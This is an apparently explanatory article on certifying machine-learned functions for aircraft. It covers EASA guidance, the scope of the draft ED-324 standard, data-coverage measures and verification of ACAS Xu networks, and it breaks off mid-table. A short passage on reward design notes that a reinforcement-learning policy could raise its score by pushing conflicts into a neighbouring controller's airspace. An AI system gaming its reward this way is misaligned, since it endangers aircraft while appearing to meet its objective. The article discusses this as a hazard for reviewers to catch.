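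The developer then designs the model, choosing the type and size of network, the measures of success, and the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. If only one image in 100 contains an aircraft, a network that never reports one is right 99 per cent of the time, and a loss that treats every wrong answer alike would barely penalise it. The developer therefore has to make a missed aircraft count for more than a false report, and explain how much more. A written plan that records these choices and the reasons for them lets a reviewer check that the developer did not adjust the success criteria after seeing the results.

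The training log should record the versions of the data and code, the settings and the random starting weights, so that a reviewer can trace the delivered model back to the raw data. EASA also expects the developer to identify the hardware and software used for training. If the developer wants to argue that the training process reliably produces a safe model, it must also qualify that hardware and software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate the evidence on the finished model.

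To verify the trained model, the developer runs it on the test set and works out how far the result can be trusted. EASA asks for quantified limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. For a test set of n independent encounters in which the detector misses a share p, a standard approximation for the highest plausible miss rate, at 99 per cent confidence, is

p + 2.33 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

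If the detector misses 10 of 500 aircraft, the measured rate is 2 per cent but the upper limit is about 3.5 per cent, which fails the 3 per cent requirement. If it misses 100 of 5,000, the measured rate is the same but the upper limit is about 2.5 per cent, which passes. The formula counts encounters rather than images because 1,000 successive pictures of one aircraft provide little more information than a few of them. The limit is valid only if the test encounters resemble those the drone will meet. Theoretical bounds based on a network's size and structure are usually much too loose for large networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with some theoretical analysis.

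### From the trained network to the aircraft

After training, the model has to run on the aircraft's smaller computer, where developers often store the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft when its score exceeds 0.5. A score of 0.503 on the training computer might become 0.498 on the aircraft, and the detector would then miss the other aircraft. The developer therefore documents every conversion and runs both versions on the same inputs to show that the differences do no harm. Existing standards, such as DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, still apply to the code and electronics that run the network.

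The developer then repeats the verification on the target hardware, which may reveal problems that did not appear on a desktop computer, most obviously with timing. If a light aeroplane closes at 60 metres per second, half a second of extra processing reduces the warning distance by 30 metres. Graphics processors run neural networks quickly, but their timing is hard to guarantee because many calculations compete for the same memory. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* analyses whether such processors can comply with the agency's guidance on electronic hardware and multi-core processors, and the difficulties involved. This step produces test results and timing measurements for the computer that will fly. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

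The W ends with an independent check of the data and the learning process. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, describes this check as a final gate before conventional verification resumes. Engineers then test the whole system against its requirements as they would any other, for example by measuring the risk ratio with the detector's real errors included.

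### What the draft standard covers

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983, as SAE International and EUROCAE presented it in August 2025, will cover only part of this field. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic services. The function must come from supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and stay fixed once in service. The developer still carries out a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for anything stricter than development assurance level C.

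The limits for ground systems are AL 3 on the DO-278A scale and SWAL 2 on a European scale of software assurance levels. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue and put human factors and information security outside the scope of the first, although the value of advice to a controller depends on how the controller uses it.

The committee has repeatedly missed its publication dates. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page gave the end of 2025. SAE International's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and brought about 1,800 comments. In August the committee was still working through them and aiming to publish in June 2026. By then EUROCAE had opened its own consultation (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International planned a second ballot for March 2026. A June 2026 presentation from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems,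 gave the end of the year as the new publication date. In late October, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

ED-324/ARP6983 remains unpublished as of early December. Reinforcement learning is still excluded, since EUROCAE now plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for that technique. The committee has not announced any change to the level C limit, although it could still make one before publication.

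The table below compares the three kinds of learned function with the August 2025 scope. The criticality column gives likely classifications, since only a hazard assessment of the actual product can confirm them.

| Learned function | Technique | Criticality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector that draws a pilot's attention to other aircraft | Allowed | Probably level C or lower | Covered |
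| Traffic detector that a drone depends on to avoid aircraft | Allowed | Could be level B | Excluded by criticality if level B |
| Neural copy of the ACAS Xu table | Allowed, because the table supplies the answers | Level B, if classified like TCAS II | Excluded by criticality |
| Reinforcement learning policy that suggests turns to a controller | Not allowed | Could be AL 3 or lower | Excluded by technique |
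| Reinforcement learning policy that separates aircraft automatically | Not allowed | Probably stricter than AL 3 | Excluded by both |

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not accept a lower assurance level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. To justify a lower level, the developer would need to add a conventional component that limits the harm when the learned one is wrong, and show that this safeguard works.

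To bring a reinforcement learning policy under the standard, a developer might also record its choices in a few million traffic situations and train a second network to imitate them. This is supervised learning in form, but the standard's approach to data depends on the examples being correct. For ACAS Xu, the examples come from a table that committees have examined and accepted, whereas here they would come from the policy itself, which nobody has assured. A perfect copy would therefore reproduce the policy's mistakes.

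Supervised learning can still contribute to separation. EASA's use cases in Issue 2 include a program that predicts aircraft's rates of climb and descent, and tools for spacing arrivals by time. Radar later records an aircraft's actual rate of climb, so the developer has a correct answer for every training example. If a conventional program uses the prediction to detect conflicts, and the hazard assessment assigns the learned part AL 3 or lower, that part could fall within the standard's scope.

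### When the experience comes from a simulator

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper. According to EASA (2026), Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers level 3 systems, which Issue 2 left out. Comments closed on 12 August, and in December EASA still listed the paper as proposed.

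*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the opening chapters, describes a W whose first half now covers scenarios and stored knowledge as well as data. The developer must show that these are correct, complete and representative. The paper also widens the machine-learning constituent into an "AI constituent", so that the same process can apply to other techniques.

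Scenarios partly replace the data set. For a separation policy, a scenario might specify where 20 aircraft enter a sector, how fast they fly, what the wind is and how long pilots take to respond. What happens next depends on the policy's own actions. A policy that turns aircraft early will rarely encounter two aircraft a mile apart, so it gets little training in resolving such a conflict. A reviewer can inspect the scenarios before training starts, as with a set of images, but also needs a record of the situations that training produced.

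The usual items of evidence then have rough counterparts:

| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Training images | Scenarios, and the simulator that plays them out |
| Labels that give the right answer | A reward that scores each outcome |
| Check for wrong labels | Check that safer behaviour earns more reward |
| Separate test images | Scenarios kept out of training, preferably run in a different simulator |

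A reward needs the same scrutiny as a safety requirement, because its numbers determine which risks the policy will accept. If a designer subtracts 100 for a loss of separation and 1 for a turn, a turn that would remove the risk entirely increases the expected reward only when the chance of losing separation exceeds 1 per cent. Discounting raises that threshold for events further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the threshold is 1.8 per cent for a loss of separation one minute away. For a loss ten minutes away, turning now lowers the expected reward even if the loss is certain.

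A reviewer can't see any of this from the two numbers the designer chose, and might reasonably think "100 for a loss of separation" is strict and approve it. A better review would calculate the thresholds for several look-ahead times, compare them with the performance requirement, and look for ways the policy could earn reward without being safe. For example, if the simulator penalises only losses of separation inside the sector, the policy can improve its score by pushing conflicts into the next controller's airspace.

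*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent from Project Bluebird, a British research project. The agent's reward combines safe separation with several other objectives. It trains in a simulated copy of the airspace, and its policy stays fixed when researchers apply it to live traffic data, so it would satisfy the draft standard's ban on adaptive learning. During training, the agent picks its actions at random, using probabilities set by its network. A developer would have to state whether this continues in service. If it does, the same traffic could produce different advice at different times, and testing each scenario once would not be enough.

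The simulator also needs to be assured. In supervised learning, a fault in the training software usually shows up when the model performs badly on real test images, but in reinforcement learning the developer may use the same simulator for training and testing. If the simulated aircraft climb faster than real ones, the policy learns to rely on climbs that real aircraft cannot achieve, and testing in the same simulator does not reveal the error. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment, which is hard here because the environment supplies all the experience.

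In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn (2025) gives an example of how much training conditions matter. The policy kept the minimum separation in every baseline run, but in only 90 per cent of runs with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent of runs in heavy wind. After training included wind, the figure for heavy wind rose to 95 per cent. Senczyszyn also lists an improved reward and functional safety limits among the countermeasures, and derives safety requirements from the failures.

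The rise in successful runs from 55 to 95 per cent shows that missing conditions in a simulator can be as serious as missing images in a data set. But one run in 20 still failed, and the developer had by then trained on the kind of wind used in the test. A new claim of robustness would require tests with disturbances the developer had not yet used, and a repeat of the earlier tests to show that retraining had not made anything worse.

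*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, because the version for supervised learning does not directly apply to reinforcement learning. In the adapted method, the developer builds the safety argument in repeated rounds as the component changes. The paper demonstrates the method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding, which is a much simpler task than separating 20 aircraft whose pilots respond at different speeds.

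### Whether the limits are too cautious

In its first proposed AI rules, EASA, like the committee, limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continued learning in safety-related systems. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this lets low-risk uses advance faster while more critical ones face stronger safeguards. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, whose comment period had closed in March.

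There are good reasons for this caution. Authorities have little experience of learned functions in service, and no technique for assuring them at the strictest levels is generally accepted. The evidence is also largely statistical, so showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million hours takes about 100 times as much testing as showing that it occurs less than once in 100,000. If an early approval at level B went wrong, it could also set back safer uses of the same technology.

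The FAA has already used a low-risk function to learn what evidence to ask for. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The network was classified at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document for settling questions that existing rules do not answer. The agreement can be used under several technical standard orders.

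The objection to these limits is that they exclude the functions that most need a standard. A developer of a level D adviser can negotiate with the authority case by case, and an oversight would do little harm. An agreed process would be worth far more for a function that steers aircraft away from each other. Without one, each applicant must propose its own method, and each authority must judge that method without shared criteria.

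This objection is strongest for the neural copy of the ACAS Xu table. The level C limit depends on how much harm a failure could do, not on how easily a reviewer could find the fault. It permits a traffic detector for pilots but excludes the ACAS Xu copy, although only the copy can be checked against a table of correct answers. The committee could reasonably make an exception for networks that imitate an approved reference, with extra requirements for their behaviour between the reference's entries.

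Excluding reinforcement learning is easier to defend. The committee would have to define what makes a reward acceptable and how closely a simulator must match real traffic, but research so far offers only proposals and small demonstrations on both. A standard written now might require developers to produce documents that don't show the resulting policy is safe.

There are signs of progress on criticality. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines a learned function at the strictest assurance level. It uses Overarching Properties, an approach in which the developer argues directly that a system does what it should and has no harmful extra behaviour, instead of completing a fixed list of tasks. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed Issue 3 would let an EASA board lower a function's assurance level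 by one step if the function clearly makes flying safer overall and its failure could not be catastrophic.

Reducing the assurance level by one step would take collision avoidance logic from level B to level C, the draft standard's limit. The developer of a neural network copy of ACAS Xu would have trouble justifying that reduction by comparing the copy with the original table, because even a perfect copy would be no safer. The developer would have a better case for a drone whose computer lacks the memory to hold the table, since the alternative might be a less capable system or none.

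Developers of separation policies will probably wait longest for a standard. EUROCAE's report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, will only identify what is missing, so the committee must still write and ballot a second issue of the standard. If the first issue is published at the end of December, it will have taken about 20 months from the close of its first ballot. At that pace, even if the first ballot on the second issue closed in June 2027, that issue would not be published before 2029.

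## Defining operating conditions and showing that the data cover them

Test results are valid only if the test conditions resemble those in service, so a reviewer needs to know which situations a network's test data contain and how often each occurs. The developer therefore writes down the conditions in which the network is meant to work, called its operational design domain, and shows that the training and test data cover them. Researchers have developed a usable format for describing this domain. Developers must choose their own measures of coverage and pass marks, because EASA asks for evidence without saying how much is enough.

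### Writing the domain

The concept of an operational design domain comes from the car industry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) adapts it for aircraft, and its approach is central to the guidance that the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee is drafting.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used pyCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system, as a worked example. The neural networks in pyCASX compress advice tables modelled on ACAS X, with one part giving vertical advice and another horizontal. Werner and colleagues describe the operating conditions of the whole system in an "operational domain" and those of the learned component alone in an operational design domain.

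Both are tables in which each row gives a condition, a range, and the word "include" or "exclude". For example, the system-level table includes Class C airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 ft and excludes adverse weather. Nobody may operate the system in an excluded condition. Any condition missing from the table counts as irrelevant, so the developer has to check that each omitted condition makes no difference.

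To get from the system to the vertical network, the DLR team dropped conditions that don't affect vertical advice, such as latitude, and converted the rest into the form the network receives. The network works with the difference in altitude, not with each aircraft's own altitude. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 ft per minute while the other descends at the same rate, the difference changes by 10,000 ft in a minute, which matches the range the team chose. These are some of the 16 entries:

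| Condition | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the other aircraft | Aeroplane | Constant |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft per minute | Blank |
| Altitude difference | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Blank |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 seconds | Blank |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Constant |
| Satellite positioning error | None | Constant |

Werner and colleagues set the reaction time to zero to match earlier research. Taken literally, this excludes every human pilot, while TCAS allows five seconds. A real applicant would need to define a range of delays and have data that cover it.

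The blanks in the last column are a bigger problem. EASA requires a distribution for each parameter, but the team left the distribution blank wherever the value varies, because it would depend on data not yet collected. If a developer fills in the column from its own data set, the data set will automatically match the distribution, so comparing the two won't show whether the data cover the operating conditions.

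Specifying several ranges also means that the system must work in every combination of them. The system-level table allows aeroplanes to fly at any speed from 0 to 600 knots, so it includes an aeroplane standing still in mid-air. EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, which would remove such cases. It defines an edge case as one with a rare value for one parameter, and a corner case as one with rare values for at least two. It expects developers to identify both and to separate out the infeasible corner cases.

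EASA's MLEAP project used only six parameters to define the domain of a similar network. Werner and colleagues point out that the definition does not specify the type of aircraft, so it would include helicopters, and that it gives neither distributions nor units. The missing units led them to misread its upper speed limit of 1,200 as feet per minute, or about 12 knots, when the figure only makes sense in feet per second, or about 710 knots.

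### Two properties of the data

EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole domain. The developer's own data requirements define what counts as sufficient. A data set is representative if its items are drawn independently from the right distribution, so that situations appear in the data about as often as they do in operation.

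Suppose a developer has two sets of 1,000 encounters. For each encounter, the developer records only whether the system's own aircraft is climbing or descending and whether the other aircraft is above or below it. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common in real traffic.

| Combination | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft above, own aircraft climbing | 1 | 0 |
| Other aircraft above, own aircraft descending | 997 | 500 |
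| Other aircraft below, own aircraft climbing | 1 | 500 |
| Other aircraft below, own aircraft descending | 1 | 0 |

Set A is complete because it contains every combination, but its proportions are badly wrong. Set B has the right proportions on each parameter, with the other aircraft above the own aircraft in half the encounters and the own aircraft climbing in half. But the own aircraft never moves towards the other one, so the set contains none of the encounters that matter most.

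A representative sample can still be incomplete. If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs once in 100,000 encounters, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A developer who adds such encounters on purpose makes the data more complete but less representative.

### Comparing the data with a target

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure representativeness one parameter at a time. The developer first chooses a target distribution for each parameter, using the best source available. The preferred source is real operating data, followed by a representative simulation, an assumption based on physics, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates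 further. In every case, the developer records the source and the reasoning.

For their own demonstration, the DLR researchers used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions to set target distributions. They chose a normal distribution for vertical speed, because aircraft mostly fly at steady, moderate rates. For the time to closest approach they chose a uniform distribution, because a simulator that records at regular intervals produces as many rows at 40 seconds as at 10. They then compared these targets with 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations run for other purposes.

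EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others, for this comparison. The developer divides the parameter's range into bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n × pᵢ)² ÷ (n × pᵢ)

where Oᵢ is the number of rows in bin i, pᵢ is the share the target assigns to that bin, and n is the total number of rows. If χ² exceeds a limit, the test rejects the data.

A χ² test can reject data that closely match the target shares if there are enough rows. For example, encounters could be sorted into three bins, according to whether the other aircraft is well below, nearly level or well above. The target shares are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and the data contain 24.5, 51 and 24.5 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would object to. The usual limit for χ² with three bins is 5.99. With these shares, χ² is 0.4 for 1,000 rows and 4 for 10,000, so the data pass. For 2 million rows it is 800, so the data fail.

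The same thing happened in the DLR study, where the test rejected every parameter, even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but many rows in these data are successive moments of one simulated flight.

Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures of how large the difference is, instead of testing whether one exists. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

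D = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

where P is the target share of a bin and Q is its share of the data. It is zero when they match, and it grows quickly where the target expects data that are missing. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from the chi-squared statistic:

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

Suppose the data in the three-bin example are more concentrated near level:

| Other aircraft | Target P | Data Q | P × ln(P ÷ Q) | (Q − P)² ÷ P |
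|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1277 | 0.04 |
| Nearly level | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.1682 | 0.08 |
| Well above | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1277 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0872 | 0.16 |

The divergence is 0.087, and V is √0.16 = 0.40. The researchers propose these bands for interpreting such results:

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.05 | Under 0.10 |
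| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The data in the example are "good" by the divergence but a "fail" by V, because the V bands are much stricter. For small differences the divergence is roughly half the square of V, so a divergence of 0.05, the limit for "excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is "poor".

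Empty bins are another difficulty, because the divergence becomes infinite if a bin that should hold data under the target has none. The researchers therefore give every empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1 per cent of the data then adds 0.09 to the divergence, enough to rule out an "excellent" rating. If they had chosen one in a billion, it would add 0.16.

### What the DLR study found

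The study reports these results for the two parts of pyCASX:

| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
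| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The proposed rule requires every bin to contain at least one row and both measures to be within tolerance, for example "good" or better. Four of the eight parameters pass.

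Filling bins is not enough, because data can cover most of a range without matching the target distribution. The data span 93 per cent of the range of altitude differences, but most rows have a difference of no more than 500 ft, while the target spreads them much more widely. The target may be wrong here. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, and that distributions taken from surveillance data would be better.

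The "excellent" rating for the other aircraft's speed also means less than it appears to, because the study's domain covers only 845 to 868 ft per second, a band about 14 knots wide. Werner and colleagues allowed 0 to 600 knots. A developer can improve any coverage figure by narrowing the domain, so a reviewer has to check the domain before the rating.

The published V figures are inconsistent with the published formula. For the vertical network's time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows give a χ² of about 3.3 under that formula. The limit for 100 bins is about 123, so the data should have passed the chi-squared test easily, yet the study reports that they failed by a wide margin. Most likely, the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, a step that appears in the study's discussion but not in its formula.

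If so, the formula as printed would give values about ten times higher for every parameter with 100 bins. Altitude difference, vertical speed and bearing would fail, as they do on the divergence measure, and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate". The only three parameters to pass would be the two times, which are nearly uniform because of how the simulator records them, and the speed in its 14-knot band.

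### Counting combinations

Measuring one parameter at a time cannot reveal a gap like the one in set B. A companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026), tests for completeness by dividing every parameter into bins and checking whether each combination of bins contains at least one row.

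The vertical network has the same five inputs as the ACAS X table for vertical advice. The researchers divided them into 100 bins for altitude difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for time and 9 for the previous advisory. Multiplied together, these give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced the number in two stages:

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 |
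| Other aircraft always level, previous advisory ignored | 192,000 |
| Encounters judged unable to become dangerous removed | 76,416 |
| Present in the data | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction uses two rules. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 ft of each other in the time left. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 ft per minute, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

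100 + 3,200 × τ ÷ 60

where τ is the time left in seconds. At 10 seconds it is 633 ft. From about 26 seconds, the entire range of 1,500 ft matters. This rule is sound as long as the other aircraft stays level, because it holds whatever the network advises.

The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Stefani and colleagues consider these non-critical, but that assumes the network will not make a safe situation dangerous. If the own aircraft is 300 ft below the other and descending, a wrong "climb" advisory could cause a collision. A developer who follows this rule would not have to test the network on such encounters.

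The earlier reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, removes far more combinations. The researchers ignored the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But ACAS X needs it to recognise reversals, and a network could handle the same encounter well after "climb" and badly after "descend". Restoring the previous advisory's nine values would increase the 76,416 combinations to nearly 690,000.

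The data contained 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, and more than two-thirds of those fell among the encounters that the rules then removed. The low figure is not a criticism of the simulations, because they were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which a developer can turn into new simulations. Running these would show that the developer had tested the network on those combinations, but not that the network gave the right advice.

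Only three inputs vary in the demonstration. A separation service might have to handle 20 aircraft. If each could be in just ten positions, there would be 10²⁰ combinations before counting speeds or headings. For larger domains, the researchers suggest grouping related parameters, using wider bins where precision matters less and, if the authority agrees, leaving out very unlikely combinations.

EASA may not expect the data to cover every combination. In one objective it calls for test data that cover the whole domain, but in another it asks the developer to evaluate the network's performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". If that means every pair of bins, the five inputs of the vertical network produce 19,280 pairs, compared with 55 million combinations. Pairs are much easier to cover, but a small altitude difference, a high closing speed and little time left may be dangerous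 only when all three occur together.

### No agreed pass mark

EASA's 2024 guidance requires test data with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" and gives no figure for either. It suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each, but lets the developer choose the box size and the required count.

EASA's own research has not supplied the numbers. ForMuLA, a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace, applied the chi-squared test to a network that predicts how much longer a part will last. According to Stefani and colleagues' summary of its report, the test could reject data that looked like a good match, and changing the significance level changed the result. To check completeness, the project divided the data by mission type and operating environment, and people judged the coverage by eye.

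The MLEAP project's first task concerned the completeness and representativeness of data. According to EASA, the project's consortium consisted of LNE, Airbus Protect and Numalis. MLEAP identified several tools, including plots that compress many parameters into two or three dimensions so that people can spot clusters and empty areas. Based on MLEAP's work, EASA concludes in its guidance that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

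The DLR bands are an attempt to fill the gap and are presented as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The V bands come from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences. They describe the size of an effect and are unrelated to how much a mismatch affects safety.

Suppose the network in the three-bin example gives bad advice in 2 per cent of encounters when the other aircraft is well above or below, and in 0.1 per cent when it is nearly level. The overall failure rate is 1.05 per cent with the target shares but 0.67 per cent with the shares in the data. The test therefore understates the failure rate by about a third, even though the data count as "good" by the divergence measure. If the two failure rates were swapped, the same mismatch would make the test overstate the overall rate.

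No single threshold would suit both a camera image and an altitude, so there is a case for leaving it open. But a developer who is free to choose the target, the bins, the treatment of empty bins and the threshold can adjust them until the data pass. EASA recognises part of this risk and advises developers to set requirements for their methods before using them. Authorities could go further, without fixing a universal number, by requiring the developer to settle all four choices before collecting the data and to show how far a mismatch of the permitted size could change the measured failure rate.

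### When there are no operating data

EASA prefers real-world test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model and may be tested entirely on that model's output. A neural network that copies the ACAS X table appears to fit this exception. Because the table supplies the expected outputs, the developer can include every combination of its inputs in the test data. The table does not show how often each situation occurs, but encounter models fitted to radar tracks can provide those frequencies for today's airliners.

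There are no flight tracks for an air taxi that has not entered service and has no defined routes. In that case, the DLR procedure uses simulation, which risks circular reasoning. If the same traffic simulator generates both the data and the target they are checked against, the two will agree even if real air taxis fly quite differently. The target therefore needs a separate source, such as another group's simulator or the operator's planned timetable.

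Physics determines some of the distributions. For example, the time to closest approach falls at a constant rate in a steady encounter between any two aircraft. How often two air taxis will cross at the same height depends on routes and demand, so it cannot be derived from physics. Data collected under human controllers, however plentiful, would have the wrong distribution for a separation service, because the turns the service instructs affect which conflicts arise later.

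A developer can rely less on any one guess about traffic by testing each part of the domain thoroughly and reporting a separate failure rate for each. The developer can then calculate the overall rate for several plausible kinds of traffic, as in the three-bin example. If the network meets its requirement in all of them, the missing data matter less. If it fails when many aircraft cross at the same height, the authority knows which conditions to restrict.

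EASA also allows the learned component's domain to be narrower than the whole system's. An operator could begin on a few routes with light traffic, record the encounters that occur, and use them to replace the assumed distributions before asking to widen the domain.

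## Verifying a neural network and limiting what it can do

Even good test data leave gaps, because distance, speed and heading vary continuously and tests can cover only some of their values. To deal with the untested inputs, researchers can prove mathematically that a network behaves properly over a whole range of inputs, or add a component that overrides the network where its advice would be wrong. Much of this work uses neural networks that compress the advice tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft.

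### Compressing the table

The calculation behind ACAS Xu's turn advice produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers first made it 180 times smaller by dropping entries where neighbouring values hardly differ. The smaller table still holds scores for five options in each of 120 million situations: "clear of conflict" (no turn), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. At four bytes per score, it takes up 2.4 gigabytes. Older avionics computers can hold roughly 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) tried to compress the table further in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

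Simpler methods did not work well enough. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes picked a different manoeuvre from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 weights took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and differed from the table's choice in 2 per cent of situations.

Every table entry served as a training example, but the usual measure of error, the squared difference between scores, gave poor results. If the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and a right turn at 9.9, a network that gets each score wrong by 0.1 can rank the right turn higher and advise it instead. The researchers therefore increased the penalty for errors that lowered the best manoeuvre's score or raised another's. The network then reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 per cent before.

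The network also took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer's team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The first set of small networks was less safe than the table, so the team removed a source of abrupt jumps from the training scores and took account of the penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight. They compared the results in 10 million simulated encounters:

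| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Probability of an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Probability of reversed advice | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table. The difference of 0.02 amounts to 21 NMACs in 10 million encounters, too few to show that the networks are safer. Averages also don't show where the networks and the table disagree. The single large network gave different advice from the table in 2 per cent of 120 million situations, or 2.4 million, and some of those could be dangerous.

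### How a proof works

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that range. A computer program then tries to prove this property or to find a counterexample, an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. The program may run out of time before doing either.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method with a network that has one input x, two neurons and one output y:

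first neuron = max(0, x)

second neuron = max(0, −x)

y = first neuron + second neuron

Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The paper states the property that this network's output y always equals its input x, which can be checked for every x between −1 and 1. If x is positive or zero, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so y = x and the property holds. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y = −x, which is x without its minus sign. An input of −0.5 therefore produces 0.5, which is a counterexample to the property.

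A quick way to check that y never exceeds 1 in the same range is to work out the limits of each neuron separately. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that the two neurons can't both be positive at once. Splitting the problem into the same two cases proves it for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, because y is x in one case and −x in the other, and neither can exceed 1.

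Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, so each network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs avoid most of them by first calculating limits on each neuron's input. If the input is always positive within those limits, for example, the program can skip the negative case.

Reluplex also puts off splitting as long as possible. It begins with a guess that violates some of the network's equations and repairs them one at a time. To find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5, it sets every variable to zero and then raises y to 0.5. It adjusts the first neuron to match, then x, and finally the input to the second neuron. All the equations now hold with x = 0.5, without any splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

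### From hours to seconds

The Reluplex team checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one. These are six of them:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
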